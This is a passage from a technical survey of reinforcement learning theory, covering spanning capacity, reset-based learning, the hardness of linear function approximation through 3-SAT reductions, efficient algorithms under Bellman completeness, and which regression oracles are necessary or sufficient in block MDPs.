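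A class can be huge and still have a small spanning capacity. One example is the class that has, for each state, a policy that plays action 1 there and action 0 everywhere else. In a deterministic environment, these policies can leave the all-zeros path at no more than H places, so together they reach at most H + 1 state-action pairs at any step. Jia and colleagues show that about H³/ε² episodes are enough to learn this class, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many states there are.

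Spanning capacity, 𝒞, nearly determines the sample complexity if the learner has a generative model, which returns a sample of the reward and next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The sample complexity then lies between 𝒞/ε² and H𝒞·ln|Π|/ε², up to constants and the dependence on δ. If the learner can only run ordinary episodes from the start, a small capacity is necessary for sample-efficient learning but not sufficient. Jia and colleagues construct classes with capacity 2^(O(√H·log H)) that require 2^(Ω(H)) episodes for an accuracy of 2^(−√H). Their environment consists of so many combination locks that the learner almost never sees the same one twice, whereas a generative model would let it return to one lock repeatedly.

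### Better access to the environment

Spanning capacity is a worst case over all environments. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot, in general, do better when the actual environment is easy to cover, even with a generative model and a complete policy class. In their environments, some reset distribution has a coverage ratio of only 2, but the learner is not given that distribution. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a member of Π within 1/8 of the best then needs 2^(Ω(H)) samples.

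The proof uses a block MDP with a good and a bad hidden state at each step. After one wrong action, the learner stays in the bad state for the rest of the episode. The good state has 2^H possible observations and the bad state has 2^(2H), so a learner that queries the generative model at an arbitrary observation will almost certainly pick one from the bad state. The only practical way to reach the good state's observations is to play the right actions, which the learner doesn't know. HOMER could solve such combination locks because its regression class could distinguish the hidden states. Here the learner has only a policy class, and it almost never sees the same observation twice.

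Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that agnostic learning also takes 2^(Ω(H)) samples when the learner has a reset distribution, as PSDP assumes, but completeness does not hold. Their construction has a coverage ratio of 6. They add decoy states that follow the same transitions as the good states but have the opposite reward at the end. A reset lands in a good state with probability 1/4, in a decoy with probability 1/4, and in a bad state, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, with probability 1/2. A correct sequence of actions gets a reward of 1 from a good state and 0 from a decoy, so it succeeds with probability 1/2, with 1/4 coming from good states and 1/4 from bad ones. A wrong sequence leads to a bad state and also succeeds half the time, so the resets give no information about which sequence is right.

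The decoys would fail if the learner could return to the same final observation and try both actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combine this kind of reset access with the reset distribution and call the result hybrid resets. With hybrid resets, their algorithm PLHR needs only polynomially many samples in block MDPs, for any policy class and without a class of decoders. It requires a stronger form of coverage, pushforward concentrability, which means that the probability of reaching any observation in a single transition is at most C times its probability under the reset distribution. PLHR builds a small tabular model in which every policy in Π has nearly its true value, then returns the policy that does best in the model. This last step still requires a search over Π, and the theorem bounds only the number of samples, not the computation.

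### The realizable case

The lower bound for resets depends on Π not containing the optimal policy. Li's essay lists as an open problem whether a reset distribution with good coverage is enough in the realizable case, where Π does contain the optimal policy, and Li guesses that it is not. Li (2026) has since proved this in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, using the language model GPT 5.6 Pro to obtain the results.

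Li's construction again hides a sequence of binary actions, but the signal from the resets now depends on getting all the remaining actions right. From a "verifier" state in the first half of the episode, a perfect sequence gives a reward of 1. For any sequence with a mistake, resets give 0 or 1/2 equally often, wherever the mistake is. Learning the later steps first, as PSDP does, does not help because resets in the second half give the same rewards whatever the learner does. A reset in the first half gives a signal only if the learner guesses at least the whole second half of the sequence at once. An ordinary episode from the start gives a reward of 1/2 if the first half of the sequence is right and 0 otherwise. Either guess takes 2^(Ω(H)) episodes. The coverage ratio is at most 4, even over all policies, not just those in Π. Like the theorems of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, this one covers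 deterministic algorithms that return a member of Π, and it shows that for them realizability cannot replace completeness.

Under pushforward concentrability, the answer changes from exponential in H to exponential in √H. Li proves that no algorithm of the same kind can do better, and gives one, BlockPSDP, that achieves this rate. PSDP's errors can grow by a factor of C at every step. BlockPSDP learns L steps at a time, playing random actions throughout a block and then following the policy it has learned for later blocks. Errors now grow only at the boundaries between blocks, but reweighting a block costs K^L. The number of episodes contains the factor

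K^L · C^(2(H/L − 1)).

With H = 100 and K = C = 2, the factor is about 10^60 when learning one step at a time, 10^30 when treating the whole episode as one block, and 270 million when using ten blocks of ten steps. BlockPSDP also requires more of its oracle than PSDP does. For each block, the oracle must find the policy with the highest total return on the recorded episodes, counting only episodes in which the policy agrees with all L recorded actions.

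## Hard problems with easy regression

The earlier sections assumed oracles for classes in which supervised learning may itself be intractable, so the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems could come from supervised learning alone. One way to rule this out is to study a class for which regression is easy. Suppose the learner knows a feature map that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, and only has to find the right weights. Least squares then means solving d linear equations in d unknowns, which takes a laptop well under a second for d = 1,000. Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that finding a good policy can still be intractable.

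### When both optimal value functions are linear

Let V*(s) be the value of state s under optimal play and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and playing optimally afterwards. The assumption is that

V*(s) = θ·ψ(s) and Q*(s, a) = w·φ(s, a),

where the learner knows the features ψ and φ but not the weights θ and w.

The obvious method, fitting Q* backwards from the last step, needs about d^H samples. At each step, the learner picks about d landmark state-action pairs whose features combine, with small coefficients, to give the features of every other pair. It estimates the landmarks' values and extrapolates to the other pairs. Mahajan, in a talk also called *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the method needs this many samples because the error can grow by a factor of d at every step. A refinement reduces the number of samples to d^√H, which is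 still 10^10 for d = 10 and H = 100.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Classes*, showed that a polynomial number of samples is enough. Substituting the linear forms into the Bellman equation gives

w·φ(s, a) − E[r] − θ·E[ψ(s')] = 0,

where s' is the next state. This is linear in the unknown weights, and it stays linear when the learner averages it over the states that a policy visits. Running one policy therefore yields one linear equation in 2d unknowns for each step of the episode.

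The algorithm, BiLin-UCB, first discards every pair (w, θ) that violates θ·ψ(s) = max_a w·φ(s, a) in some state. This takes no interaction, because the features are known. Among the pairs that fit all the equations collected so far, it chooses the one with the highest predicted starting value and runs the corresponding greedy policy. The gap between the predicted and the actual value equals the sum of the errors in that policy's H equations. As with OLIVE, a gap means that at least one equation is new. There can be at most 2d new ones per step, so without sampling noise the loop ends within about 2dH rounds.

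Choosing the pair (w, θ) is the computationally hard step. For θ·ψ(s) to equal the maximum of w·φ(s, a) over actions, it must be at least w·φ(s, a) for every action, which is a list of linear inequalities. It must also equal w·φ(s, a) for some action, so the algorithm has to determine that action in every state. BiLin-UCB loops over all linear functions.

The sample bound depends on both V* and Q* being linear. According to Mahajan's summary, if only one of them is linear, polynomially many samples suffice for a constant number of actions, but exponentially many are needed once there are about d^(1/4) actions.

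### From a formula to a decision process

Kane and colleagues start from 3-SAT formulas with v variables that have either exactly one satisfying assignment, w*, or none. (From here on, w stands for an assignment.) They write true as 1 and false as −1, and turn the formula into an MDP with deterministic transitions:

1. A state consists of an assignment w and the number l of steps taken so far. At the start, every variable is false.
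2. In each state, the agent faces the first clause that w violates. It has three actions, each of which flips one of the variables in that clause.
3. The episode ends when the agent reaches w* or has taken H steps. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability g(l, w) and 0 otherwise, where

g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, w*))/(H + v))^r.

Here dist(w, w*) is the number of variables on which the two assignments differ, and r is a whole number to be chosen later. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, all rewards are 0.

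One of Mahajan's examples has four variables, and its only solution makes x₃ false and the others true. When all four are false, the first violated clause is "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". Flipping x₁ or x₂ moves the agent closer to the solution, and flipping x₃ moves it further away. If the agent flips x₁, the next violated clause is "not x₁ or x₂ or x₃". Flipping x₂ then leads to "not x₁ or x₃ or x₄", and flipping x₄ completes the solution. A helpful action always exists because the solution w* satisfies the clause that the current assignment w violates, so the two must differ on at least one of that clause's variables.

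A helpful flip adds one to l and subtracts one from the distance, so their sum stays the same and g is unchanged. A bad flip increases the sum by two. The best policy therefore makes only helpful flips, and V*(s) = g(l, w).

This function is linear in suitable features. The distance equals (v − w·w*)/2, so g is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of the unknown w*. Kane and colleagues treat each product of up to r of these entries as one unknown weight. Its coefficient depends only on w and l, which the learner can see, so the coefficient can serve as a feature. This requires at most 2v^r features. Q* is also linear, because transitions are deterministic and Q*(s, a) is the V* of the next state.

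### Why a good policy solves the formula

Kane and colleagues set the maximum episode length H to v^r, where v is the number of variables. With 100 variables and r = 3, an episode can last a million steps. An agent that goes straight to w* then gets the reward with probability above 0.999, while one that runs out of steps gets it with probability at most (v/(H + v))^r, or about one in a trillion. Any policy whose value is within 1/4 of the best must therefore end at w*, so following it once reveals the satisfying assignment.

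To use a reinforcement learning algorithm as a 3-SAT solver, we have to simulate this environment without knowing w*. The transitions and features follow from the formula, and we can compute the reward at w* by checking whether the assignment satisfies every clause. Only the reward for running out of steps depends on the unknown distance, so the simulation always gives a reward of 0 there. The algorithm would behave differently in the real environment only if it received a nonzero reward for running out of steps. If it runs for at most v^(r²/4) steps, this is so unlikely that replacing the rewards lowers its probability of success from 9/10 to no less than 7/8.

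The argument works for any polynomial running time because r can be set as large as needed. When r goes from 2 to 3 with 100 variables, the number of features rises from 20,000 to 2 million, but the chance of a reward for running out of steps falls from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion. The number of features grows as v^r, while the chance shrinks roughly as v^(−r²). For an algorithm that runs in time d^q, setting r = 8q is enough to make it unlikely to receive such a reward. The resulting 3-SAT solver takes time of order v^(16q² + 8q), which is polynomial because q is fixed.

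A 1985 theorem of Valiant and Vazirani extends this to all formulas by giving a fast randomised way to turn ordinary 3-SAT into the version with at most one solution. A polynomial-time learning algorithm would thus imply NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe. RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Two actions are enough for the result, because the agent can make each three-way choice in two stages.

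Unlike the NP-hardness of OLIVE, this theorem covers every algorithm. It applies even when the learner can query the reward, transition and features at any state, so the better access that helped in the previous section doesn't help here. A least-squares oracle doesn't help either, because least squares takes polynomial time for linear functions. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls the oracle would therefore still run in polynomial time without it.

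The transitions encode the formula and the formula determines w*, so the learner has enough information to find w* but no fast way to compute it. The hardness also depends on noise in the rewards. If the environment returned exactly g(l, w) instead of a Bernoulli reward with that mean, a reward of one trillionth would be as informative as a large one, and the learner could solve for the weights by Gaussian elimination.

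### Exponential lower bounds

NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial time but not, for instance, time d^(log d). A stronger assumption, the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, states that for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm can decide 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Under this hypothesis, the construction above gives a lower bound of about d^(log d/log log d). The construction cannot give a much larger bound, because an algorithm that plays long enough will eventually observe some of the hidden rewards.

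Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, redesigned the game so that its rewards stay hidden for an exponentially long time. In each round of the new game, the agent goes through the variables and decides which to flip. The expected reward is a product with one factor per round. Each factor falls almost exponentially with the number of flips in its round, and falls faster in later rounds, so the agent does best to make all the helpful flips in the current round. Because one round is enough for this, the optimal value involves only one low-degree polynomial of the distance and remains linear in a modest number of features.

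An agent could try to keep the reward high by flipping nothing, so the game forces it to flip variables in violated clauses. The construction guarantees many forced flips by using formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable, and in which each variable appears in few clauses. For such formulas, an assignment that satisfies nearly all the clauses is enough to prove that a solution exists. Until the agent finds such an assignment, many clauses remain violated and the reward shrinks quickly.

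The running time must grow exponentially in the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The best known algorithms take time exponential in d or √H, whichever is smaller. A second construction gives a lower bound that nearly matches the √H, but only when d is at least H^(log H). The 2023 paper left open whether the same bound holds when d is polynomial in H.

### Linear values for some policies or for all

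One response is to assume that more value functions are linear. Linear Q^π-realizability goes furthest, requiring the Q-function of every policy π to be linear in the known features. Polynomial-time algorithms exist under this assumption when the learner has access to a generative model.

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study an intermediate case in which values are assumed to be linear only for the policies in a given class Π. The learner must do nearly as well as the best policy in Π. This is the agnostic problem of the previous section with linear values added. One of their classes contains every policy that picks the action maximising θ'·φ'(s, a), for some weights θ' and a second known feature map φ'. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in this class is NP-hard, even with a generative model. For softmax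 policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(θ'·φ'(s, a)), the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis implies a lower bound on running time that is exponential in roughly d^(1/3).

So it isn't enough for a large, natural family of policies to have linear values, probably because policy improvement produces policies outside the family. The learner estimates a Q-function in terms of φ and acts greedily on it, but the policies in Π are greedy in terms of φ', so the improved policy is not guaranteed to have a linear Q-function.

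### Bonuses instead of a search

Tabular MDPs are trivially linear, with one feature for each state-action pair. They are tractable because the learner can be optimistic about one state at a time. It adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as it visits the state more often, then computes values backwards by dynamic programming. It does not have to find a single function that is both optimistic and consistent with all the data, which is the computationally hard step in OLIVE and BiLin-UCB.

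Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended this to linear MDPs, whose transition probabilities and expected rewards are both linear in the known features. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, goes backwards through the steps. At each one it uses least squares to fit weights ŵ to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and then sets

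Q(x, a) = min{ŵ·φ(x, a) + β·√(φ(x, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x, a)), H}.

Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the past data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β scales the bonus. If that multiple is 1 and the learner has seen one unit feature vector 99 times but has never tried a direction at right angles to it, the bonus is β/10 for the vector it has seen and β for a unit vector in the untried direction.

The bonus is not linear in the features, so adding it could leave the previous step with a regression target that no linear function fits well. Linear transitions prevent this because, as in every low-rank MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in φ. Everything in the algorithm has an explicit formula except the maximum over actions, which the learner can find by trying each one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improved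 the regret by a factor of √(dH) with a computationally efficient algorithm, reaching the best achievable rate up to logarithmic factors.

### Choosing among too many features

Someone still has to supply the features. If they don't know which ones matter, they can include every candidate and hope that a small subset is enough. In a k-sparse linear MDP, only k of the d features are relevant. The number of samples needed should depend on k and log d, but trying every subset is infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000.

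Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, gave the first algorithm for sparse linear MDPs that needs few samples and runs in polynomial time. Standard methods alternate between learning features and exploring with them, and exploration is efficient only if the learned features are sparse too. The learning step must therefore solve a proper sparse regression problem, which is probably intractable. Golowich et al. instead limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in Lasso, rather than the number of non-zero weights. This replaces the search over subsets with a convex problem.

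The transitions need similar treatment, since a linear MDP can have infinitely many states. The algorithm solves a convex program to find an "emulator", a set of estimated transition probabilities to a manageable number of representative states. The emulator is accurate enough to predict the averages that matter for exploration, and the algorithm uses it to build a policy cover. The same method handles block MDPs whose decoder is a shallow decision tree, using polynomially many samples and slightly more than polynomial time. This is one of the few cases where a learner provably finds its own representation without an oracle.

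### Linear Bellman completeness

A weaker assumption than a linear MDP is linear Bellman completeness, which requires that for every weight vector θ there is another, θ', with

E[r + max_a' θ·φ(x', a') | x, a] = θ'·φ(x, a).

Linear Bellman completeness is exactly what least-squares value iteration needs when it has good data, and it holds for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory. However, the condition applies only to backups of maxima of linear functions. The bonus in LSVI-UCB can take its value estimates outside this class, so the next regression problem can be non-linear.

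Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, found a bonus that doesn't. They draw a random weight vector u from a normal distribution with covariance Λ⁻¹, so that it varies most in unexplored directions, and use

F(x) = E[max_a u·φ(x, a)].

For each fixed u, completeness makes the expected value of the maximum at the next state linear in the current features. An average of linear functions is linear, so F is linear too. For example, if a state has two actions with features 1 and −1, the maximum is |u|. If u has standard deviation σ, the bonus is the average of |u|, or about 0.8σ, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

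Each step's regression has to predict the bonuses of all later steps, so its errors grow and it needs a larger bonus. Without a cap, the bonuses would reach d^(O(H)). LSVI-UCB caps its values at H, but an ordinary cap would break linearity again. Golowich and Moitra construct a smoother cap that preserves linearity but introduces a factor exponential in the number of actions K. The sample complexity and running time are both (HdK/ε)^(O(K)), which is polynomial for any fixed K but grows very quickly with K.

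Deterministic transitions remove the dependence on K. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that explores by adding random noise to the fitted weights, but only in directions the data do not cover. Suppose the features have three coordinates and the third has been zero in all the data. The noise then changes the estimated values only of states with a non-zero third coordinate, and sometimes raises them enough that the agent visits those states. Each such visit adds a dimension to the data, so this can happen at most d times per step. If the noise were added in every direction, it would have to exceed the estimation error at each step, and the weights could grow exponentially with H.

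The method mentioned in the opening section needs an oracle over all states and actions. The March 2026 algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues replaces this oracle with a step-by-step search for reachable directions. It takes a direction outside the space found so far, defines a reward for moving along it, and finds the best policy for that reward by least squares. The transitions are deterministic and the defined reward has no noise, so enough independent examples determine the weights exactly. If the resulting policies almost never leave the known space in any remaining direction, no other policy does so much more often, and the algorithm can move on to the next step. Otherwise it adds a dimension to the known space, at most d times per step.

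Random starting states cause few problems, because among n + 1 independent draws of a random vector in d dimensions, the last lies outside the span of the others with probability at most d/(n + 1), which is about 1% for d = 10 and n = 1,000. Once the algorithm knows the reachable directions, it estimates the real rewards and plans as if the estimates were exact.

Planning with estimated rewards also avoids the assumption in Golowich and Moitra's theorem that the weights of all value functions are bounded. Wu and colleagues show that this assumption is stronger than it seems. If S states all lead to one state with a reward of 1, a single backward step turns a weight vector with one entry of 1 into a vector with S entries of 1, and in other examples the weights can be arbitrarily large.

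In the July 2026 version of their paper, Mhammedi and colleagues still describe the general case as open. Nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for random transitions and many actions, or proved that none exists.

### Freezing the policy

Adding features can break linear Bellman completeness, just as it can break the completeness conditions in the previous section, but it never breaks linear Q^π-realizability. Linear MDPs satisfy both assumptions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that modifying a linearly Q^π-realizable MDP slightly, by skipping certain states, turns it into a linear MDP.

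The known polynomial-time algorithms for Q^π-realizability need a simulator because they repeatedly return to the same state to replace outdated data. A return recorded under an earlier policy may be a poor estimate of what the current policy would earn. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem when transitions are deterministic. Its algorithm permanently fixes its choice of action in a state once the data cover every action there. After each episode, it stores only the return from the last step at which it was still uncertain. All later choices on that path were already fixed, so repeating the action from the same state would produce the same path, and the stored return does not go out of date. With random transitions, the same action might lead to an unfamiliar state, where the choice is not yet fixed.

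| Setting | Guarantee | What replaces the search |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | regret √(H³SKN) | separate values and bonuses for each state |
| Linear MDP (Jin and colleagues) | regret √(d³H⁴N) | bonuses that keep regression linear |
| Sparse linear MDP (Golowich and colleagues) | samples polynomial in k, K, H, 1/ε and log d | convex relaxation |
| Linear Bellman complete, few actions (Golowich and Moitra) | samples and time (HdK/ε)^(O(K)) | a specially built bonus |
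| Linear Bellman complete, deterministic (Mhammedi and colleagues) | samples and time polynomial in d, H and 1/ε | exact regression and counting dimensions |
| Linear Q^π, deterministic (Ke and colleagues) | regret dH³√N | frozen choices |

N is the number of episodes, and the regret bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

### What a sample bound tells a practitioner

BiLin-UCB needs polynomially many samples both for linear MDPs and for MDPs in which only V* and Q* are linear. Linear MDPs have an algorithm made of explicit formulas, but the second class has no polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP. The sample bounds don't reflect this difference because they measure only how much experience would identify a good policy, given unlimited computing time. If training fails with more data than that, lack of data is probably not the cause.

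It also follows that good features are not enough, as Mahajan concludes for representation learning. Even if a network's last layer could represent V* and Q* perfectly, the remaining search might still be intractable. Knowing how the environment behaves is more useful. Ke and colleagues point out that most of the randomness in common benchmarks such as CartPole and the MuJoCo robot simulations comes from the starting state, so deterministic transitions are often a reasonable assumption, though linearity is harder to check.

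The hardness results are also limited to the worst case, and real tasks rarely encode a 3-SAT formula. Efficient algorithms exist for linear Q* with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state if the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin. In the hard MDPs, the margin can be far too small. With 100 variables and r = 3, all the actions available near the end of a failed search have values below about 10⁻¹², so the margin between them is even smaller.

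## Which oracle is necessary and which is enough

With known linear features, a least-squares oracle adds nothing, because least squares can already be solved efficiently. In a block MDP the decoder is unknown, and regression over a large class of decoders may be intractable, so it matters which oracle an algorithm assumes. The algorithms described so far rely on classification, linear programming, regression on pairs of observations and min-max optimisation. Rohatgi and Foster complain that theorists have mostly used oracle efficiency as a yes-or-no test, which distinguishes reasonable algorithms from exhaustive search but doesn't provide a way to rank them against each other.

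Reductions allow a finer comparison of oracles. An oracle is sufficient for a task if some polynomial-time algorithm solves the task by calling it. It is necessary if any fast algorithm for the task would yield a fast implementation of the oracle. Assuming a necessary oracle is not restrictive, because the task has no fast algorithm if the oracle has no fast implementation. An oracle is minimal if it is both necessary and sufficient.

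An oracle that does nothing is trivially necessary for every task, and one that returns the optimal policy is trivially sufficient. In online learning, the natural candidate for an oracle that is both necessary and sufficient is a routine that finds the best fixed decision for past data. It is necessary because offline optimisation is a special case of online optimisation. Reinforcement learning has no such obvious candidate.

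### Regression on one observation and on two

Let Φ be a class of decoders, each of which maps observations to hidden states, and let φ* be the true one. In one-context regression, the oracle receives independent examples (x, y), where x is an observation and y is 0 or 1. The labels satisfy

E[y | x] = f(φ*(x))

for some unknown function f of the hidden state. The oracle must return a predictor R with

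E[(R(x) − f(φ*(x)))²] ≤ ε.

Suppose x is a picture of a front door and y records whether the heating was on. The heating is on 80% of the time when the door is open and 10% of the time when it is shut. A good predictor returns about 0.8 for any picture of an open door and about 0.1 for any picture of a shut one. It doesn't have to label the door as open or shut, or belong to any particular class.

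Few examples are enough if computing time is unlimited. With S hidden states, the error can be as low as (S + ln(|Φ|/δ))/n after n examples, up to constants. For two states, 2^100 decoders and δ = 0.05, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 7,400 examples, ignoring those constants.

In two-context regression, each example has two observations, and the label depends on both hidden states:

E[y | x₁, x₂] = f(φ*(x₁), φ*(x₂)).

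Suppose two pictures of the door are taken an hour apart, and y records whether a motion sensor in the doorway went off in between. The sensor goes off with probability 0.9 if the door's position differs between the pictures and 0.2 if it is the same. If the door is equally likely to be open or shut in each picture, independently, then either picture alone gives a prediction of 0.55 whatever it shows, and only the two together are informative. The definition also requires that the two observations be related only through their hidden states. Once you know the state behind one picture, its other details must not help you predict the other picture.

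A two-context oracle can also perform one-context regression. Algorithms typically use one-context regression to estimate values, which depend on one hidden state, and two-context regression to learn about transitions, which connect two hidden states. For example, HOMER uses two-context regression to detect fake transitions.

### An action as a guess

One-context regression is necessary for reinforcement learning in block MDPs. The proof turns a regression dataset into a two-step game and lets a reinforcement learning algorithm play it. Each example (x, y) provides one episode. The agent sees x but not y, and its action is a guess a, chosen from a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. It then reaches a rewarded state with probability

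1 − (a − y)²

and an unrewarded one otherwise. This is a valid block MDP, because the distribution of y depends only on the hidden state behind x. If y equals 1 with probability p in that state, the chance of the reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (a − p)²,

which is highest when the guess is p.

For a picture of an open door, p is 0.8. A guess of 0.5 earns the reward 75% of the time, 0.8 earns it 84% of the time, and 1 earns it 80% of the time. For a shut door, the best guess is 0.1, which earns the reward 91% of the time. If half the pictures show an open door, the best policy has a value of 0.875. A policy that always guesses the overall average, 0.45, has a value of 0.7525. The difference, 0.1225, is exactly the mean squared error of that policy's guesses as predictions of p. Any policy whose value is within 0.01 of the best therefore predicts p for the heating with a mean squared error of at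 most 0.01.

A fast reinforcement learning algorithm for block MDPs with decoders in Φ would give a fast regression algorithm for Φ. For one-step problems, a fast regression algorithm would also give a fast reinforcement learning algorithm, so one-context regression is the minimal oracle for these problems.

### Where the labels come from

Regression is also enough in some problems with longer horizons. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich et al.) lists two such cases. In one, the learner already has data covering everything any policy could reach, so it can fit values backwards from the last step. In the other, hidden states change deterministically. An earlier result shows that regression is also enough in block MDPs where the best action is better than the others by a clear margin.

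In the deterministic case, the learner can create its own labels. In a combination lock with two actions, for example, it chooses between them at random and labels each observation with the action that preceded it. The two actions lead to different hidden states, so a predictor of the label also tells the states apart, even though the learner doesn't know which action is right.

Golowich and colleagues prevent this by constructing environments in which every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states. An agent must therefore respond to what it observes to explore, but it has no obvious source of labels for learning what the observations mean.

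### The noisy-parity assumption

The hardness proof uses noisy parities with far more noise than the opening section's example. Each label is the parity of a random string u with an n-bit secret, flipped with probability 1/2 − δ for a tiny δ, so it is almost a coin toss. On the order of n/δ² examples are enough to identify the secret by trying every candidate. The assumption is that for δ = 2^(−n/log log n), no algorithm recovers the secret in time polynomial in 1/δ. The best known method, published by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman in 2003, takes time 2^(O(n/log log log n)), which is longer than any polynomial in 1/δ.

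At some noise level, therefore, replacing δ with roughly δ² makes the problem much harder. If this replacement never increased the running time by more than a fixed polynomial factor in n and 1/δ, one could start at a noise level that existing algorithms handle comparatively well and repeat the replacement until the assumption failed. Golowich and colleagues build an environment in which regression corresponds to a parity problem with advantage about δ over a coin toss, and exploration to one with advantage about δ².

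### A hidden bit that cancels

The simplest version has two steps. The first hidden state is a random bit b. If the agent plays 0, the next hidden bit is the same, and if it plays 1, the next bit is the opposite. Each observation contains three things:

- a random string u;
- the parity of the bits of u that the secret selects, plus the hidden bit and a noise bit, with all sums modulo 2;
- an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, which anybody who knows the secret can decode.

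A learner with labels can cancel the hidden bit b. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the label equals b with probability 0.6. Adding the label to the observation's parity bit modulo 2 removes b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity, flipped with probability 0.5 − 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.498.

An exploring agent has no labels, but it has pairs of observations from the same episode. After correcting for its action, it can add the two parity bits, which again cancels the hidden bit but leaves two noise bits. The result is a parity of u₁ + u₂ flipped with probability 0.5 − 2 × 0.01² = 0.4998. The advantage over a coin toss is a tenth of what it was with labels, and the difference grows as δ shrinks.

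This describes only one way of exploring, so Golowich and colleagues cover all algorithms by showing how to use any exploration algorithm to solve the harder parity problem. Given an example (u, c) with advantage 2δ², they draw a random string u' and a random bit c'. The agent first sees (u', c') and, after playing a, sees (u' + u, c' + c + a). These pairs have exactly the same distribution as the environment's, and a similar method supplies the encrypted copies. The simulation therefore works without knowing the secret or the hidden bit.

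A good policy cover must contain a policy that reaches hidden bit 0 almost every time, which is possible only if the policy's action usually matches b. A solver for the easier parity problem then recovers the secret, using the policy's actions as labels.

Ordinary encryption would not separate regression from exploration. If the observations were only secure encryptions of the hidden state, labels would be as useless as pairs, and regression would be as hard as exploration. Public-key encryption would not separate them either, because anyone could generate observations from a chosen state and label them, so if regression were easy, exploration would be easy too. Noisy parities fall between these two cases, since one can change the hidden bit of an observation without knowing its value.

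### From two steps to many

In the two-step environment, random play reaches both hidden bits half the time, so it explores reasonably well. The full construction makes random play fail by having the agent guess a fresh random bit at every step. The hidden state is the current bit and the number of correct guesses so far. With 20 guesses, random play gets them all right about once in a million episodes, while an agent that can decode its observations gets them right every time. Any fixed sequence of guesses does exactly as well as random play, so labelling observations with actions still reveals nothing.

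Golowich and colleagues keep regression comparatively easy in this environment by correlating the noise within each observation. A label may depend on the count of correct guesses in a way that the learner can detect only by adding several of the observation's parity bits together. With independent noise and δ = 0.01, a sum of five bits would have an advantage of less than two in a billion. With the correlated noise, any such sum has the same advantage δ.

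They conclude that for every constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least

(HKS·ln|Φ|)^C

times as long as regression with error 1/(HKS)^C. If the product HKS·ln|Φ| is 10,000 and C is 3, the factor is a trillion. No reduction with a fixed polynomial overhead can therefore work for every family.

The result has two limitations. Regression is easier only on observations that policies in these environments could generate, though a reinforcement learning algorithm would naturally use such data. Regression is also the faster of the two problems, but both take more than polynomial time in the length of the secret.

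### An oracle with nothing to predict

Another theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is to earn a reward. The environment is again a guessing game, with a reward for getting every guess right. The observations now come from a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed scrambling of the data that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random permutation.

Every observation looks like a meaningless string to a fast algorithm. The algorithm can label observations in any way and send them to the regression oracle, but it can't make the labels depend noticeably on the hidden state. The best predictor is therefore nearly constant. The algorithm could have found this constant by averaging the labels, so the oracle call gives it nothing new.

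If pseudorandom permutations resist attacks that take less than a certain exponential time, then for some constant c > 0, any algorithm with a regression oracle either takes time at least 2^(N^c) or needs regression errors below 2^(−N^c), where N = HKS·ln|Φ|. This bound is much larger than the one in the exploration theorem. However, regression without the oracle is just as intractable in these environments, so the theorem shows that the oracle is useless there, but it doesn't show that regression is easier than reinforcement learning. Both theorems remain true if the oracle must return a predictor built from a decoder in Φ.

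### Two observations make regression enough

Two-context regression lets the learner estimate the probability that a pair of observations is a real transition rather than a fake one made by combining observations from different episodes. In the two-step environment with the hidden bit, suppose the agent always plays 0. The two observations in a real transition then have the same hidden bit, while the bits in a fake transition agree only half the time. If half the pairs are real, the probability that a pair is real is 2/3 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. A one-context predictor learns nothing, because the probability is 1/2 given either observation alone.

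Rohatgi and Foster prove that this kind of regression is enough for reward-free exploration in every block MDP. Reward-free exploration here means finding a policy cover that contains, for every hidden state, a policy whose chance of reaching that state is within ε of the maximum. Their algorithm follows HOMER's plan and returns at most H²S² policies. It needs polynomially many episodes, but the regression must be very accurate. The algorithm treats two observations as similar if their transition predictions differ by less than a tolerance γ, which is the sixteenth root of the allowed regression error. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore requires a regression error of 10⁻¹⁶.

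They also give the first proof that two-context regression is necessary. The obvious approach of showing the agent both observations in turn and then asking for a guess fails because the label depends on both hidden states. The chance of a reward after the second observation would still depend on the first, which a block MDP doesn't allow.

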